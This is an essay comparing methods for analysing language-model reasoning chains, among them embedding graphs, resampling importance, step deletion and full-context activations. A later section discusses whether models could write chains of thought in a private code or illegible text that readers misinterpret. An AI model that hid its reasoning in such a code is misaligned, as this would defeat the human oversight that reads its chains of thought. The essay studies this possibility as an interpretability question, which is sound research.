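Encoding text alone is also useful for comparing models. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) studied how two kinds of training change a model's reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate reasoning chains from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it for correct answers. They sampled 256 responses to each problem from models trained with SFT, RL, both or neither. They embedded every sentence alone and grouped the vectors into 2,000 clusters. Each cluster is a node in a graph, and each response is a path through the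 graph.

RL concentrated the paths on a few nodes, while SFT spread them out. When Matsutani and colleagues ranked the nodes by number of visits, visits fell off down the ranking about 2.5 times as steeply after RL and about a third as steeply after SFT. They built the graphs from text embeddings because each model's activations lie in a different space, so graphs built from those would not be directly comparable.

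In *Topology of Reasoning* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues instead clustered a model's activations at each step, which implies that the context was present. They found about five cycles per chain in reasoning models trained on a stronger model's output, significantly more than in the corresponding base models. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) also clusters steps with their context, using last-layer activations accumulated up to each step.

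A cycle means different things in the two kinds of graph. In a graph built from isolated sentences, "Let me check that." always leads back to the same node, whatever the model is checking, so that node looks like a hub. If the graph is built from activations, checks of the first and last calculations may fall in different clusters. Some of the concentration that Matsutani and colleagues found could therefore come from RL making models reuse stock phrases. Their comparison between models still holds as a finding about the models' text.

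Tyagi and colleagues tested how much such a graph preserves. They generated 1,000 chains for each prompt, cut them into short fragments and embedded each fragment alone. They merged fragments into a cluster only if every pair in it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75, and a language model decided borderline cases. An earlier version of their method had merged any two similar fragments, which produced clusters where each fragment resembled the next but the first had little in common with the last.

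They then used the graph to predict how often the model would answer correctly from a given point in a chain. They measured the true rate by letting the model continue 150 times from that point. Across six test puzzles, the graph had the lowest average error, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro given 20 sample chains. But always predicting 50 per cent had a lower average error than Gemini without the samples, and than versions that compared embeddings directly instead of clustering them. Isolated fragments seem to preserve some information about where a chain is heading, though none of the methods predicted it well.

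### Resampling a chain 100 times

Bogdan and colleagues measure a sentence's importance by letting the model write something else in its place. For a sentence S, they generate one set of 100 continuations that keep S and another set that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence T and then the rest of the chain. The prompt and all the sentences before S stay in place in both sets. The basic measure compares the final answers:

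resampling importance = KL[answers after T ‖ answers after S]

KL is the same divergence that Bogdan and colleagues use for attention suppression.

The model often writes much the same sentence again, however. After "3x = 15" it will nearly always write some version of "So x = 5." The final answers then barely change, whether or not the step matters. Bogdan and colleagues therefore add a semantic filter, which keeps only the continuations in which T differs from S:

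counterfactual importance = KL[answers after T, given similarity(S, T) < 0.8 ‖ answers after S]

The similarity is the cosine between the two sentences' embeddings, and the encoder processes each sentence without its context. The threshold of 0.8 is the median over all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so the filter treats about half the pairs as different.

Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time after the original sentence or a paraphrase of it, and 30 per cent of the time after a real alternative. If 60 of 100 replacements are paraphrases, accuracy after replacement is 60 per cent without a filter, a drop of 20 points. A filter that removes every paraphrase gives the full drop of 50 points, and one that misses 20 of the 60 gives a drop of about 33. In this example, the imperfect filter underestimates the sentence's importance, but by less than using no filter would.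 Estimates become noisy when few alternatives remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases with fewer than ten.

By this measure, sentences that plan or express uncertainty matter more than those that recall facts or calculate. If importance is instead measured by making the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations matter most. The chain about the hexadecimal number 66666 shows why the two measures disagree. Expected accuracy falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. An immediate answer at that point does not reflect the rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

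Bogdan and colleagues also measure how one sentence affects a particular later sentence F:

importance of S for F = P(F appears later, if S stays) − P(F appears later, if a different sentence replaces S)

F counts as appearing if any sentence in the continuation has a similarity of at least 0.8 to it. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the sentence "Starting with the 4's." by 0.39. Later, a sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of another check of the 4s by 0.22.

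A context-free comparison is useful here because F can appear anywhere in a new chain, after sentences that were not in the original chain. Those sentences alone could change F's full-context vector.

### Deleting a step and asking people what it did

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tests whether a reasoning step depends on an earlier one by deleting the earlier step, keeping the problem and all the other steps, and having the model write the later step again. The model always chooses the most likely token, so random sampling can't cause a difference between the old and new versions. Another language model rates how similar the two versions are. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 means that the later step depended on the deleted one, and a rating of 8 or more means that it did not. The paper discards ratings in between.

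The step directly before the target is never deleted, because without it the model would be back at the point where it wrote that step, and would write it again.

Levy and colleagues applied this to chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 grade-school problems, and turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a chain up to a target step and marked four earlier steps, only one of which affected the target. As a hint, it showed how the target would begin without that step. The 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The best participant scored 48 per cent. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the majority was right 40 per cent of the time (42 in the paper's abstract).

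With only 50 questions, a score of 29 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's chains and 20.9 per cent on Qwen's, so the result also depends heavily on the model. Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how models use reasoning text.

Some of the errors may instead reflect an odd definition of dependence. In one question, a download has to restart from the beginning, and the target step is a question about whether this means losing all progress. Most participants chose the step about the restart. The official answer was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When Levy and colleagues deleted that sentence, the model began its next step with "Let me break it down step by step."

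So the model had replaced the deleted sentence with a near copy. It might have generated a question about the lost progress a few sentences later, but the test compares only the next step, so it counts a delay as a change. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by searching the whole continuation for a match. The participants' answer reasonably described what the target step was about, even if deleting that step would not have changed the model's next sentence.

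### How far the criticism reaches

Based on the accuracy gap, Nikankin and colleagues write that methods which encode steps in isolation "might miss such signals", and cite these two studies as examples. But both studies change the chain and let the model continue with the prompt and the other earlier steps present, so anything the model carries over from them can affect the result. Neither study predicts importance from a context-free vector. Bogdan and colleagues also use attention weights and attention suppression, which both require running the model on the complete chain.

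In an appendix, Bogdan and colleagues train a probe to identify a single sentence's category, such as planning or calculation, from last-layer activations averaged over the sentence's tokens. Its macro-F1 is 0.71. F1 combines false alarms and misses in one score, and "macro" means that all eight categories count equally. They don't state whether the model processed each sentence alone or within its chain, but the latter is more likely because their other work on activations uses complete chains. The importance measures don't depend on this probe.

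The criticism therefore applies only to the comparison of two sentences. That comparison can fail in both directions. Take a problem with 3 boxes of 4 red pens and 2 boxes of 6 blue pens, and this chain:

1. There are two colours of pen to count.
2. Let me start with the red ones.
3. I multiply the number of boxes by the pens in each box.
4. So it is 12.

Suppose an analyst deletes step 2 and the model starts with the blue pens instead. Since 2 × 6 is also 12, the model again writes "So it is 12." A judge that receives only the two sentences will rate them as identical and wrongly conclude that step 2 had no effect on step 4, when it determined which pens the 12 refers to.

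The judge can also make the opposite error and rate two steps as different when they serve the same purpose. In one of Levy and colleagues' questions, the model has to calculate 25 per cent of 16, and the target step is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After they deleted the sentence announcing the calculation, the new version began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25..." and broke off. Both versions calculate the same quantity, but the judge rated them as different. The abrupt ending may have contributed, because the fragment can look like a claim that the answer is 0.25. The judge is told to consider each step's role in the solution, but its instructions don't include the solution.

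Levy and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. They don't say whether the checkers could see the surrounding reasoning steps. If they couldn't, the checkers could have made the same errors as the judge.

The semantic filter in Thought Anchors is less exposed to the first kind of error because S and T follow the same text. If the two sentences are also identical, the model's activations are identical too, and even a full-context vector could not separate them. The filter can still fail on sentences that are almost identical. "So x = 5." and "So x = 6." may well have a similarity above 0.8, in which case the filter would discard a replacement that changes the answer. This would happen because the encoder is insensitive to digits, and adding context would not necessarily help.

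The measure of one sentence's effect on a later one is more vulnerable, because the matching sentence comes from a chain with a different history. For example, a later sentence in the page-number problem begins "Correct. And for the tens place..." In the original chain it follows a check on the 4s, but a match in another chain could be about the 8s.

Both methods could make better comparisons and otherwise stay the same. Levy and colleagues could show the judge the preceding steps. Bogdan and colleagues could compare the full-context vectors of S and T, which would differ only because of the sentences themselves. Nikankin and colleagues don't test how often either method's comparison goes wrong, and we can't infer that rate from a drop in a probe's accuracy.

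### What an isolated step leaves out

Analyses that represent every step by an isolated vector, as the text-based graphs do, are more broadly limited because many steps mean little without their context. The chains that Levy and colleagues print include "Let me do that math.", "That's straightforward." and "Wait, no." The model writes "Wait, no." in a problem about a house, after interpreting a 150 per cent increase as multiplying the value by 2.5. A vector for that step alone can represent that the model rejected something, but not what it rejected.

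Without context, repeated text gets the same vector each time, even when its role changes. For example, a calculation may produce a result the first time and simply confirm it later. This limits how accurate context-free representations can be, because models often repeat themselves. On the hexadecimal problem, Tyagi and colleagues found chains that switched between the same two strategies as many as six times.

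An isolated vector also omits what the model has already established, rejected or left open. In the page-number chain, the model finds a difference of 89 and then writes, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." The earlier counts determine whether that doubt is reasonable. The autoencoder of Yang and colleagues is a compromise. Its encoder reads the context, but training discourages it from copying that context into the step's code.

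### Text as state

A more radical objection is that the model may not use a step according to its ordinary meaning. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word, so the board must hold everything needed to continue. But it need not explain how the person arrived at each word, and the person could write in a private code.

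They describe generation in the same way:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Sₖ is all the text so far, M is the model, and ⊕ adds the next token to the end. The model may store intermediate results to save time, but it could recompute them exactly from the text. The text is therefore the only information that passes from one cycle to the next.

One example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. An ordinary version writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Another version adds 10 to everything it writes and subtracts 10 from everything it reads, so it writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Both versions work, but a reader would misunderstand the second list. Similarly, a model might use "I need to reconsider this approach" as a signal for something unrelated to reconsidering.

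If models used such codes, a sentence encoder trained on human language would group steps by the wrong meaning, and so would a language model judging similarity. The argument also applies to isolated steps whose words all have their ordinary meanings, because the state is the whole text so far and a single step is only part of it.

The strongest objection is that a private code is possible but unlikely. Models learn from human text, in which "5" nearly always means 5. Using "5" to mean something else would take extra computation and go against that training. *State over Tokens* raises this possibility and leaves the question open. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2025) supports the objection by reporting that language models struggle to reason in ciphered language.

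Nikankin and colleagues found that probes for step importance work about as well on a second model's activations as on those of the model that wrote the steps. This is evidence against a private code, which should have made the probes work worse on the second model. But the finding covers only step importance, and models with similar training could share an unusual way of using words.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluates 14 models and finds that many of them often write reasoning that people can't follow. Accuracy drops heavily when a model receives only the legible parts of its chain, so the illegible parts seem to be useful. But across many responses to the same question, illegible reasoning has no real correlation with performance. Ordinary meaning is probably a good first approximation for most mathematical steps, and it is least reliable where the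 text is hard to read.

### The costs of full-context vectors

Full-context vectors avoid the main limits of isolated ones, but they mix a step with its history. The extreme case is a recipe from *Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models* (2024), which represents a step by averaging last-layer activations over the prompt and every step so far. If step j has n tokens with an average vector m, and the text through step j has N tokens, then:

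new vector = (1 − n/N) × previous vector + (n/N) × m

If a step's vector is the average of the activations of all tokens up to the end of that step, each new step changes the average only through its own tokens, because causal attention leaves the activations of earlier tokens unchanged. In the chains that Bogdan and colleagues collected, which average 4,208 tokens, the last sentence would determine only about 0.7 per cent of its vector. Clusters of such vectors would probably reflect which problem the model is solving more than what each step does.

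Nikankin and colleagues avoid this dilution by averaging over only the step's own tokens. Attention still carries information from earlier text into those tokens' representations, and the averaged vector alone doesn't show how much.

The mixture makes steps from different problems hard to compare. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) proposes that the same logical steps about different subjects may produce paths through activation space that are shifted or rotated copies of each other. It works with the change from one step's vector to the next. If a new subject turns each vector y into Ry + b, where R is a rotation and b a shift, then the change between two steps becomes:

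(Ry₂ + b) − (Ry₁ + b) = R(y₂ − y₁)

The shift cancels, but the rotation remains. *How Hard Does It Think?* instead summarises a step by the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between all pairs of token vectors. Rotating every vector the same way leaves these dot products unchanged, but shifting every vector by the same amount does not. The summary also discards the directions of the vectors, which probably carry much of what a step is about.

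Full-context vectors also require a model whose weights are available. The transfer result from Nikankin and colleagues makes this less of an obstacle, at least for step importance. An analyst could run a closed model's chain through an open model and probe the open model's activations with all of the context present. This requires the complete chain, since a developer's summary would leave out much of the context.
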